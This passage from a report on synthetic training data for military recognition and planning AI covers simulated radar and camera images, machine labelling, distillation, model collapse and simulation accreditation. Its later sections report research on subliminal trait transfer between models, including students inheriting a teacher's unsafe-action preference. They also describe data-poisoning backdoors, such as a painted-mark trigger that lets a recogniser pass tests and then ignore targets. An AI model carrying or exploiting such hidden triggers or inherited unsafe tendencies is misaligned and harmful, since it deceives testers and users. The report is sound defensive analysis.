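Part of the remedy was domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions at random, sometimes well beyond what is realistic. Each time the program fed the network an image, it changed the brightness of the ground, the noise, the resolution and the vehicle's position, and deleted some of the brightest points. If all the simulated ground has the same brightness, the network may come to depend on that brightness and fail on darker ground. Random brightness carries no information about the vehicle, so the network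 does better by ignoring it and using the vehicle's shape. A wide range of simulated conditions is also more likely to include the real ones.

Randomisation works only on features that don't identify the vehicle. A developer can safely vary the drone target's paint, but not how many wheels it has. Kim and colleagues found that heavily altering the part of the radar signal that came mostly from the vehicle erased useful information and lowered accuracy.

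The French team also used adversarial training, in which a program finds the tiny pixel changes that would most increase the network's error, makes them, and trains the network on the altered image. This makes the network less likely to rely on delicate patterns that a real radar might not reproduce. With both techniques, a larger network and some averaging of predictions, accuracy reached 75%.

Training on real images has a similar weakness. When the researchers trained a network on real images of one T-72 and tested it on others with different equipment, its accuracy on T-72s fell from 93% to 72%. Their simulation-trained system scored 77% on the same type, but it also had a more elaborate network and training method, so the comparison doesn't show that simulated images are better than real ones. The drop does suggest that the 95% scores common on MSTAR overstate how well a recogniser would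 do on a tank it hasn't seen before.

### Better physics and more varied training

*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares MOCEM with a newer simulator, Salsa, to see how much the choice of simulator matters. MOCEM searches the 3D model for simple shapes that dominate a radar image, such as flat plates and corners, and calculates each one's echo with a formula. Salsa fires rays at the model and follows them for up to five bounces, whatever shapes they hit. The researchers used the same 3D models, materials and training method for both.

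Networks trained on MOCEM images correctly identified 80.6% of the real MSTAR images, compared with 86.4% for networks trained on Salsa images. Training on both sets raised the score to 87.9%, probably because each simulator makes errors that the other doesn't. That is about 50 more correct images than with Salsa alone, out of 3,203 images of only 14 vehicles. The team reports similar results from a blind study with other vehicles and another radar, but gives no figures.

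The remaining errors were mostly between similar vehicles. The network mistook 20% of T-72 images for the T-62, an older tank of about the same size. Counting all tanks as one type would raise accuracy to 92%. That may be enough for an army that only needs to know a tank is there, but not if an ally uses one of the two types.

In the 2026 study, Camus and colleagues used Salsa to examine waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. Networks trained without these bounces scored 77.9%. Adding a flat ground raised the score to 79.4%, and rough ground raised it to between 82.3% and 86.4%, depending on the roughness. Training on nine rough grounds at once gave 86.5%, or 87% after averaging five networks.

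The table sorts the main gains from the three studies by their source.

| Change | Source of gain | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift vehicles at random within the image (2022) | Variety | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Vary clutter, noise and resolution (2022) | Variety | 43.1% | 50.5% |
| Add adversarial training (2022) | Variety | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Use a larger network (2022) | Network | 66.7% | 73.4% |
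| Replace MOCEM with Salsa (2025) | Physics | 80.6% | 86.4% |
| Use both simulators (2025) | Physics and variety | 86.4% | 87.9% |
| Add bounces off flat ground (2026) | Physics | 77.9% | 79.4% |
| Make the ground rough (2026) | Physics | 79.4% | 82.3–86.4% |
| Use nine rough grounds instead of the best one (2026) | Variety | 86.4% | 86.5% |

Varied training brought the largest gains, but partly because it was introduced first. The 2022 study added variety without changing the simulation's physics, and the later studies improved the physics while keeping the training varied. None of these studies tested better physics without varied training.

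Varying the simulated training data helped mainly by making up for what the developers didn't know. In the 2022 study, varying the clutter, noise and resolution added 7 points compared with using a fixed clutter brightness close to the real one, and 25 points compared with using a badly chosen one. Likewise, training on nine grounds only matched training on the best single ground, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which ground was best. Tests on MSTAR can't measure the full benefit of varying the ground, because its vehicles apparently all stood on the same field. In tests on simulated images with other grounds, networks trained on one ground lost nearly 4 points, while those trained on all nine maintained their performance. Because these test images were also simulated, they are weaker evidence about real ground.

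More realistic physics simulation reproduced effects that no amount of random noise had, such as the bounces between vehicle and ground. Firing rays 100 times as densely lengthened the simulation from 7 minutes to 7 hours without improving accuracy. With far too few rays, accuracy fell to 42%.

### Camera images and a few real photographs

The drone carries a camera, and the evidence on camera images is similar. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a research review for TNO and FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, reports that several studies found increasing the variety of synthetic images more effective than making them more realistic. In an early example, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a car detector on deliberately unrealistic scenes with random lighting, poses and textures (*Training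 Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, 2018). After further training on real photographs, it did better than a detector trained on real photographs alone.

Simulated images alone can be enough to train a detector when the vehicles look very different from one another. In *The effect of simulation variety*, Eker, Heslinga and colleagues (2023) trained a detector only on simulated images of four distinct military vehicles, and it reached an average precision of 95 out of 100 on real photographs. Average precision combines precision and recall across all alert thresholds. A detection counts as correct if it names the right vehicle type and its box roughly fits the vehicle.

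Telling similar vehicles apart is much harder. Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024), in *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, used 15 types of vehicle, including several tanks and howitzers. They made 12,000 simulated images showing the vehicles at every heading against 100 backgrounds, and another 12,000 with only four backgrounds, four headings and three distances. They then added 2, 8 or 24 real photographs of each type and tested two detectors on 449 others. The table gives the average precision of one of the detectors.

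| Real photographs per type | Real only | With low-variety simulation | With high-variety simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 28 | 41 |
| 2 | 38 | 54 | 70 |
| 8 | 71 | 78 | 83 |
| 24 | 87 | 87 | 89 |

With two real photographs of each vehicle type, adding the varied simulation helped about as much as adding six more photographs per type. With 24, it added less than 3 points, and the low-variety simulation added almost nothing. A developer with two dozen good photographs of each vehicle might therefore gain little from a cheap simulator. The second detector, pretrained on a much larger collection of ordinary images, gained more with 24 photographs, rising from 90 to 95.

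It isn't clear why so few real photographs help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that the photographs correct the detector's reliance on shortcuts, which are features that identify a vehicle in the simulator but not in the real world. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on simulated images mainly in their later layers. Early layers pick out simple features such as edges, which later layers combine into objects. If the early layers already work, a few photographs may be enough to correct the later ones.

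Researchers disagree about when to add the real images. A developer can fine-tune, which means training on simulated images first and then on real ones, or mix the two throughout. *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning worked better, but in preliminary trials by Heslinga and colleagues, mixing did. The risk with fine-tuning is that the network has already overfit to the simulator before training on real images begins. Because the results conflict, a developer would have to try both methods.

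These scores probably overstate how well a detector would work on a drone. The test photographs came from the internet and mostly show vehicles close up, and the simulated camera was 10 to 100 metres away, while the example drone flies at 300 to 1,000 metres.

### Images from generative models

A generative model can make training images without a 3D model of the vehicle. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) used the same 15 vehicle types and test photographs. They used FLUX, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture step by step to match a written description. General-purpose models like this are trained on few images of military vehicles, so the researchers adapted a separate copy to each type with 8 or 24 real photographs. Each copy then made 150 new images.

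The researchers also tried guiding the generator with outlines from 3D models. The outline fixed the vehicle's shape and viewpoint, and the generator filled in the surfaces and surroundings. The table shows average precision for a newer detector than the one in the previous table.

| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 63 | 83 |
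| Generated only | 49 | 58 |
| Real and generated | 71 | 86 |
| Real and outline-guided | 76 | 88 |
| Real and simulated | 78 | 88 |
| Real, simulated and generated | 79 | 88 |
| Real, simulated and outline-guided | 83 | 89 |

The detector trained on simulated images alone scored 27, well below its score with generated ones. That comparison favours the generator because it had already learned from real photographs of each vehicle. Once the detector also trained on those photographs, simulation helped more than unguided generation. With 24 photographs, most differences between the combinations were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

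Without guidance, FLUX often showed partly hidden vehicles from the front or slightly to one side instead of at the requested angle. Fokkinga and colleagues suspect that this did little harm with 24 photographs because the internet test images tend to show similar views. It would probably matter more for drones, which view vehicles from above. Outlines fix the viewpoint but again require a 3D model.

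Generated pictures may also not match their labels. The researchers labelled each picture according to which copy of FLUX made it. Another model drew the boxes, which looked accurate when the researchers inspected them.

Making more images from the same few vehicles eventually stops helping. Snel, Eker and colleagues (2025), in *Data augmentation for vehicle detection with diffusion-based object inpainting*, used a generative model to insert extra buses, vans and trucks into real drone pictures. Detection of buses improved until there were ten times as many inserted buses as real ones, but did not improve further at 20 times. Results for vans and trucks were mixed, and detection sometimes got worse. The thousands of inserted buses were all based on the same 44 real ones, which may explain the limit.

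Generative models can also make simulated radar images more realistic. Networks trained on the altered images have reached almost 95% accuracy, but the generator needs real measurements to learn from. In an earlier experiment, Camus and colleagues found that a generator couldn't improve images of vehicle types it hadn't seen in training. Such a generator would therefore be of little use for a new enemy vehicle that nobody has measured.

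### When a detector learns the simulator

A detector can use any regularity in its training images, including ones that exist only in the simulator. Kim and colleagues showed this by mapping which parts of a radar image influenced a network's answers. A widely used network trained on SAMPLE's unmodified simulated images relied heavily on the background clutter and identified 52% of the real images correctly. When the researchers randomised the clutter and added noise, the network relied more on the vehicle, and its accuracy rose to 95%. The improvement shows that the background had been a problem. However, SAMPLE's simulated vehicles closely match its real ones, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work as well on a poorly modelled vehicle.

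The 3D models can also introduce a bias. *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024) reports that the detector did better on vehicles whose models had more polygons. The T-90 tank had 12,261 and the M109 howitzer 625. The detector also named several of the detailed types too often. Simplifying the models to about 1,000 polygons spread its mistakes more evenly across types but lowered its overall score, from 39 to between 33 and 36 for one of the two detectors tested. The researchers concluded that developers should improve the crude models instead. Variety in the training images can't fully replace realism, because random lighting and backgrounds can't restore a missing part of the vehicle.

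Developers need some real images to find these faults, which leaves fewer for training. Camus and colleagues (2025) argue that real measurements are more useful for adjusting the simulator and checking the result than for training. That is reasonable for their radar system, which reached 88% without real training images. It fits the camera experiments less well, since two photographs per type raised the score from 41 to 70.

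Suppose the army has usable pictures of 40 air-defence vehicles. The smallest test that can support a claim of 90% recall needs 29 of those vehicles, which leaves 11 for the developer. In an experiment by Heslinga and colleagues, models trained on eight photographs per type plus varied simulated data scored within 4 points of models trained on 24 photographs per type without simulated data. A good simulator could therefore let the army keep most of its real pictures for the test.

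## Training on data written or labelled by other models

Simulation helps when an army has too few pictures, but an army that has flown drones for years may have far more than its analysts can label. Suppose its archive holds 101,000 pictures of vehicles, and about 1,000 show the air-defence vehicle, but nobody has recorded which ones. A model could label the whole archive in an afternoon, and a language model could write thousands of practice reports or plans almost as quickly. Either way, a system trained on this data learns from another model's output, including its mistakes.

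### How automatic labelling works

Developers usually accept a model's labels only where its confidence is high, and leave the other pictures to people. *Pearls from Pebbles* (2024) sets out the method as a loop:

1. People label a small set of pictures, and the developer trains a first model on them.
2. The model proposes a label for every other picture, with a confidence.
3. People label a separate validation set. The developer uses part of it to adjust the model's confidence. The rest shows, for each type of vehicle, how high the confidence must be to keep label errors within a permitted rate.
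4. Labels above that threshold go into the dataset, and their pictures leave the pool.
5. People label another batch from the pool, the developer retrains the model, and the loop starts again.

Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, found that even a seemingly bad model can accurately label a reasonable share of the data, because it only has to be reliable above the confidence threshold. The hidden downside is that the validation set may have to be prohibitively large. Under the zero-failure rule, supporting an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 checked labels without a mistake, and people may need to repeat this check for each type of vehicle and each round.

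Low-confidence pictures, such as those of vehicles under netting, are often the most useful for training the new recogniser. If the labelling budget runs out and the developer drops them, the training set will contain mostly easy cases.

### Random and systematic label errors

People normally check a random sample of the accepted labels, but the number of errors they find is a poor measure of how much those errors harm the recogniser trained on them. Suppose a data set has 1,000 pictures of air-defence vehicles and 100,000 of other things, and every picture has the same 10% chance of getting the wrong label. About 10,900 pictures would be labelled "air-defence", and only about 900 of those labels would be right. The recogniser could still learn the difference, because 90% of the pictures that look like air-defence vehicles would carry that label, compared with 10% of the others.

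In general, if a share *e* of labels is wrong at random and a picture has a true probability *p* of showing a target, a network that fits the labels well will learn the probability

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

With *e* at 10%, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.86 and a true probability of 0.05 becomes 0.14. The ranking of the vehicles stays the same, so the wrong labels mainly distort the confidence. The developer also needs more pictures, because a large network trained on too few can memorise individual wrong labels.

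Now suppose the labelling model's only mistake is to label every air-defence vehicle under netting as "other", and a fifth of the 1,000 air-defence vehicles are under netting. That makes 200 wrong labels out of 101,000, or 0.2%. But the recogniser learns from these consistent labels that netted vehicles aren't targets, so its recall can't be expected to exceed 80%. More pictures labelled the same way would only make it more confident in the error. A dataset with 90% correct labels could therefore train a better recogniser than one with 99.8%.

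A random check would probably not reveal this. If people examine 299 of the pictures labelled "other", they have a 55% chance of finding no mistake.

Machine labels are prone to systematic errors because a model tends to treat similar pictures alike. The errors can get worse when each model labels training data for the next. A recogniser that has learned to ignore netted vehicles may also ignore vehicles half hidden by branches, and label them "other" in the next model's training data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier research on feedback loops in which a model's outputs are reused as labels and amplify its distortions.

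### What a student inherits from its teacher

Language models can write whole training examples as well as labels. Suppose the army wants a small language model that drafts strike plans on a laptop with no network connection. The developer has few real plans to train it on, so they use a much larger model, the teacher, to generate 20,000, and train the small model, the student, to predict each next word of those plans. Engineers call this distillation. In another version, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to all the possible next words, which carry more information than the single word that appears in the plan.

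The student learns the teacher's errors in the same way it learns the teacher's skills. One plan in the Air Force trials specified infrared-guided weapons without accounting for cloud. If a teacher regularly made this mistake, the 20,000 plans would contain a systematic error, and the student would have no other examples to correct it.

Developers can delete the plans that contain known errors, but a model trained on the remaining plans may still learn the tendency that caused them. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers trained student models on records of a teacher model carrying out tasks, using only safe records with telltale keywords removed. The students still acquired the teacher's preference for unsafe actions.

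### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They gave a teacher model a standing instruction to love a particular animal or politician, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

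One of the largest effects appeared in students based on Qwen, a Chinese model. Asked about politicians, the student of the Trump-loving teacher mentioned Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. The teachers' number lists showed little trace of their preferences. For one animal, a simple statistical classifier did barely better than chance at telling the teacher's lists from the control lists.

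The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the French model Ministral. Some student models became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Chess moves also transmitted the preferences, though generally less strongly than numbers did.

The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same pretrained network, or base model. Making the teacher favour owls also slightly changes the numbers it produces. When a student with the same starting parameters adjusts to match those numbers, it tends to change in the same direction as the teacher, so it also comes to favour owls. A student with different starting parameters would have to change differently to match the same numbers.

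*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this condition on small models whose training histories are public. The researchers counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The table shows how common these students were and how much more likely they typically were to name the animal than their own controls were.

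| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but transfer is usually far weaker without one. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. A student based on Meta's Llama then named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared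 with 57% to 80% for Qwen students.

Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers, perhaps because the text contains faint clues. Feng and colleagues examined answers from a teacher model told to favour Catholicism. After filters had removed every visible reference to Catholicism, about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". Stricter filtering roughly halved the transfer in one test but didn't stop it.

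Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. Most experiments fine-tune the student with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added parameters that takes fewer resources to train than the whole network. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a fragile product of this method, since it disappeared when they trained the whole network. In November, Feng and colleagues showed that the amount of data also matters. With 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest adapter named cats in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a student whose whole network was trained. With 500,000 lists, training the whole network also passed on the preference strongly.

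Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model under one standing instruction. When they tested it under the same instruction, it named the wolf in 98% of answers. Under other instructions, it did so in between 1% and 13%. An acceptance test that uses different instructions from those used in service could therefore miss an inherited trait.

The effect can also reach images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used only number lists to train student models that handle both text and pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's favoured subject, usually by a small amount. The students mostly picked up the subject rather than the opinion, so a teacher told to hate cats had a similar effect to one told to love them.

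Most of these experiments used simple preferences, and nobody has shown a military system acquiring a dangerous trait this way. But the main condition, that the two models share a base model, would be easy to meet. A contractor might fine-tune one copy of an open-weight model to write plans, and then train another copy on them. The same data can have little effect under one training method and a strong effect under another, so as well as inspecting the plans, a buyer needs to know which model wrote them, which base model it shares with the student, and how the developer trained the student.

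### When models train on their own output

If an army keeps retraining a model on text that earlier versions wrote, rare cases can disappear from the training data. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real reports mentions a certain missile launcher, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 new reports. The chance that none mentions the launcher is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model trains only on those reports, it has no examples of the launcher, and later generations have no way to recover it. For a vehicle mentioned in 1 in 10 real reports, the chance of this is practically zero.

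*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) used the term model collapse for the decline that occurs when models are trained on the output of earlier models. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the cycle. With none of the original text kept, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 is roughly like guessing among 20 equally likely words. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

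Later work measured the loss of rare words directly. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that in a simple model, the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it originally occurred. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes small models trained on Charles Darwin's writing. After six generations of training only on generated text, their coverage of rare words had fallen to 4% of its starting value. When 30% of each generation's training text was fresh, real text, coverage settled at 41%.

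The main objection is that developers rarely throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models on short children's stories. At each generation, they either replaced the old stories with new ones or added the new ones to the old. Error rose steadily when they replaced the stories but didn't rise when they accumulated them.

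They also explained why with a simple mathematical model. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations add ten times as much as one. If the data accumulate, generation *i* supplies only about 1/*i* of the total and adds error in proportion to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many generations follow.

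In an experiment with faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but the generated faces still lost details such as glasses and accessories. For a recogniser, netting on a launcher is a comparable detail.

Much of the dispute comes from differing definitions of "collapse". *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to the complete loss of variety. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. *Position* concluded that the catastrophic predictions mostly rest on unrealistic experiments, but that the risk of losing rare cases is real. That risk matters to an army because the vehicles it most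 needs to find are often rare.

Keeping the original data isn't always enough, either. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulation can keep a model close to the truth even as real data shrink to a tiny share of the total. The proof requires enough new examples per generation and a model whose behaviour changes smoothly with its parameters. Without such conditions, they constructed cases in which the first model was excellent but the second was likely to fail, even with the original data still in the training set. They argue that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately.

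*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026) considers a developer who adds a mixture of real and generated data each round and can't tell them apart. The paper studies the simple task of estimating the average and spread of a bell curve. The estimates converge on the true values if, and only if, a particular sum grows without limit. Each round adds to this sum the real share of the new batch multiplied by the batch's share of all the data so far. If every batch is the same size and 5% real, the sum is roughly 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. If the batches stay the same size but their real share shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, the sum stays below a finite limit and the error never disappears.

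However, convergence may be too slow to help. When less than half of each batch is generated, the number of rounds must about double to halve the squared error in the average. When 90% is generated, the number must increase about 32 times. Turgeman and Tirer's experiments with an image generator broadly agreed with the theory.

These results mostly concern errors that arise by chance as each model samples from the one before. A persistent bias is harder to correct by adding data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. According to Barzilai and Shamir, the proof assumes that some labels come from a source that differs from reality. The netted vehicles in the labelling example were a similar case, since more data with the same mistake couldn't help. Developers can filter generated data before reusing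 them, but *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that the benefit depends partly on how biased and how selective the filter is.

### Poisoned data

An enemy may also deliberately put errors into the data, which researchers call data poisoning. Some attacks make a model worse in general, while a backdoor leaves it working normally until a particular trigger appears. For the drone, an attacker might add pictures of air-defence vehicles that carry a certain painted mark and are labelled "lorry". Unless the test set happened to include the mark, the trained recogniser could pass its acceptance test and then ignore any vehicle with that mark.

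*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. About 250 were enough to install a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 40 times as much text as the smallest. If each document held 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would make up about a millionth of the largest dataset. Developers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would be difficult with a very large dataset. The percentage probably matters little because ordinary text never contains the backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no examples that contradict the backdoor.

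Diluting biased data with clean data may work better against a vague preference with no trigger. As Feng and colleagues replaced more of a teacher model's biased answers with clean ones, the student model's bias weakened and eventually disappeared.

Automatic labelling gives an attacker other ways to corrupt training data. Someone who tampers with the labelling model can falsify thousands of labels without altering any images. An enemy without access to the system could park decoys where drones will photograph them. If the labelling model mistakes the decoys for real vehicles, their images enter the training set with confident but false labels.

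### Machine-made reports in the archive

Armed forces could also contaminate their own data by accident. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, already circulates reports that no person has written or edited. In June 2025 its director, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, described a standard template that marks each one as "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says*, the agency introduced the template because it was using AI so routinely. NGA has also said that it receives more data than its analysts can process and that it is preparing to introduce generative AI, so it will probably produce more of these reports.

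It isn't publicly known whether anyone trains new models on automatic recognition reports, but it could easily happen. Suppose a recogniser misses two launchers under netting, and an automatic report records the site as empty. Years later, a developer who needs training data uses old reports to label old images. The pictures of the launchers are labelled as empty woodland, and the next recogniser learns to ignore similar vehicles. When it also reports the site as empty, analysts may take this as confirmation of the first report.

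NGA's template would help a developer leave such reports out, provided the mark stays with the content. If an analyst copies two sentences from a marked report into her own assessment without the mark, those sentences will look like human work. Turgeman and Tirer note that nobody can yet detect generated content reliably, so recording the source at the start is much easier than working it out later. The record should also name the model and version, so that developers can find every label a faulty model produced.

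Excluding all machine-made reports could leave too little to train on once machines write most of them. The army could instead keep the original images and have analysts label a random sample each year without seeing the machine's output. If the archive gains 10,000 images a year, labelling 500 of them this way would keep 5% of the new labels independent of any model.

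## How machine-generated data can be verified

People check data against ground truth, but developers mostly use machine-generated data because ground truth is scarce. An army with 40 usable pictures of an air-defence vehicle can't find a real picture to match each of 100,000 simulated ones. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, cites the same problem, that modelling a subject requires the real data the model is supposed to replace.

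One real measurement can test an assumption that thousands of simulated images share. For example, engineers can measure how much a drone's camera blurs a sharp edge and use the result to correct the blur in every simulated image. Images from generative models and labels assigned by machines rest on fewer assumptions that anyone can inspect, so people have to check more of the output directly.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

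DoD Instruction 5000.61 (2024) distinguishes between verification, validation and accreditation of a simulation and its data. Verification determines whether the simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is the official decision that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

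Suppose a developer simulates thermal images for the drone. To verify the program, the developer requests an image of a vehicle 800 metres away, facing north-east with its engine running, and checks that the image matches the request. An automatic check could find a coding error that turns every vehicle the wrong way. To validate the program, a team photographs a real vehicle outdoors with a thermal camera and compares the result with the simulated image. The team might find that the simulated engine cover is 3°C too warm.

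Whether 3°C matters depends on the use. It probably doesn't matter for teaching operators to work the controls. But it could distort a measurement of recall at dusk, when the vehicle and the field are at nearly the same temperature, by making the simulated vehicles much easier to find than real ones. The army could therefore accredit the simulator for training operators and reject it for testing the recogniser. A seller's claim that a dataset is "validated" means little without a stated use.

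Images from a generative model are harder to verify than images from a simulator, because the generative model doesn't work from a 3D model of the vehicle. An engineer who finds a launch tube missing from a simulator's 3D model can fix it in every image at once. A generative model may leave the tube out of one image and include it in the next.

### How the US military accredits a simulation

DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102, 2024) sets the procedure for simulations that replace required live data in operational and live-fire tests. It defines simulation broadly enough to include a program that makes images for the drone's independent test set. Images used only for training fall under the more general Instruction 5000.61.

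The operational test agency accredits simulations for operational tests, and the live-fire organisations accredit those for live-fire tests. They write down at the start what the simulation has to get right and how much uncertainty they will accept, because they might be tempted to relax these requirements once they had seen the results.

The simulation manager then plans the comparison with live data, listing the quantities to compare, the conditions to vary, and any omitted conditions that could affect the result. Testers predict the outcome of a live test with the simulation, run the test, and use the differences between the predicted and actual results to improve the simulation.

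Engineers must not validate a simulation with the same data they used to build, fit or train it. If they adjust a simulated engine until it matches measurements from one July afternoon, its agreement with those measurements is not evidence that it is accurate. They need measurements from another day, and preferably from another vehicle. Each improvement to the simulation therefore uses up live data that could have served as a check.

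Instruction 5000.61 makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final validation authority for simulated foreign equipment. The agency might have to judge a simulated air-defence vehicle from photographs and intercepted signals, without having measured the real one.

DoD's manual also distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, from systematic uncertainty, which doesn't. If the simulated vehicles are too warm, a test on a million images might measure recall as 96% with a tiny margin of error when the true figure is 88%. Reports must estimate both kinds, even when there are no live data for comparison.

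Accreditation covers only the part of the operating envelope where verification and validation are complete. Testers can sometimes use physical laws to extend a result to conditions they haven't tested. For example, they can use geometry to calculate how large a vehicle will look from 900 metres if they have measured it from 500, but not how snow will settle on camouflage netting. The manual warns that a lack of live data may rule out accreditation for such conditions.

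In its question-and-answer document on the new rules, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, DOT&E accepts that direct comparison won't always be possible. It says programmes should then extrapolate, estimate the uncertainty in untested conditions, and ask experts whether the results look reasonable. Experts can spot visible errors, such as a tank floating above the ground, but their opinion is weaker evidence for images meant to train or test a neural network, because a network can respond to differences that people don't notice.

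### The F-35 and missile defence

The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), built for the F-35 fighter's initial operational test, is a network of simulators in which pilots of different aircraft fly together against simulated threats. The Air Force Test Center's *AFOTEC finalizes JSE accreditation* reported that the Air Force's operational test agency had accredited the JSE. The F-35 finished its trials there in 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. The test results are classified, so outsiders can't judge how closely the simulated battles matched real flights.

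That accreditation doesn't carry over to new aircraft software. Each major version needs a matching model of the aircraft, which the programme calls an "F-35 in a box". DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2024, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, gave fiscal 2026 as the expected date for accrediting the next model. A year later, *F-35 Lightning II* gave the date as early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Accreditation covering a second site in Nevada was due by the end of fiscal 2027.

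The programme planned to deliver a first version of the model in late 2025, before completing the verification and validation needed for operational testing. The earlier report had described the goal as a model usable for training. Pilots could therefore train on this version long before testers could use its results as evidence.

The aircraft also kept changing. The programme had planned three iterations of the software that the new model represents, but needed at least 13. Testers found faults in functions that had worked in earlier versions. A model that matches one iteration may therefore not match the next. DOT&E called the number of future models under contract unacceptable and recommended funding a model for every release that adds capabilities.

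Live data were also scarce. The test office doubted that enough suitably equipped aircraft would be available for realistic formations. None of the services had measured an F-35's radar signature in flight since the initial operational test, although such measurements show how well the aircraft's stealth lasts. If stealth declines with age and the simulation still uses the original values, the simulated aircraft will survive more often than the real one would.

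DoD's manual also covers the US missile defence system, where evidence from live tests is even harder to collect. An intercept normally destroys both the target and the interceptor, whereas an F-35 can fly again after a test. Under the zero-failure rule, five successful intercepts out of five would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least about 55%. Nobody can safely stage a realistic attack by dozens of missiles, so testers have to simulate one.

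When live data are limited, the manual suggests dividing a model into parts and validating each part and the connections between them. For missile defence, the parts might be the radar, the incoming missile's flight, the interceptor and the communications network. The connections need their own checks because accredited models can produce wrong results together if their assumptions differ. Suppose the radar model reports where a warhead was a tenth of a second ago, but the interceptor model uses this as the warhead's current position. If the warhead is travelling at 7 kilometres a second, the error is 700 metres.

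A simulated attack is better evidence that interceptors can reach their targets than that they can tell warheads from decoys. Above the atmosphere, a warhead's path follows well-understood laws of motion, so testers can extend results to routes they haven't tried. But how a decoy looks to an interceptor's sensor depends on choices the enemy keeps secret. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* called for significant and sustained investment in test infrastructure, partly to imitate threats from newer technologies such as hypersonic weapons.

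### Comparing generated data with real data

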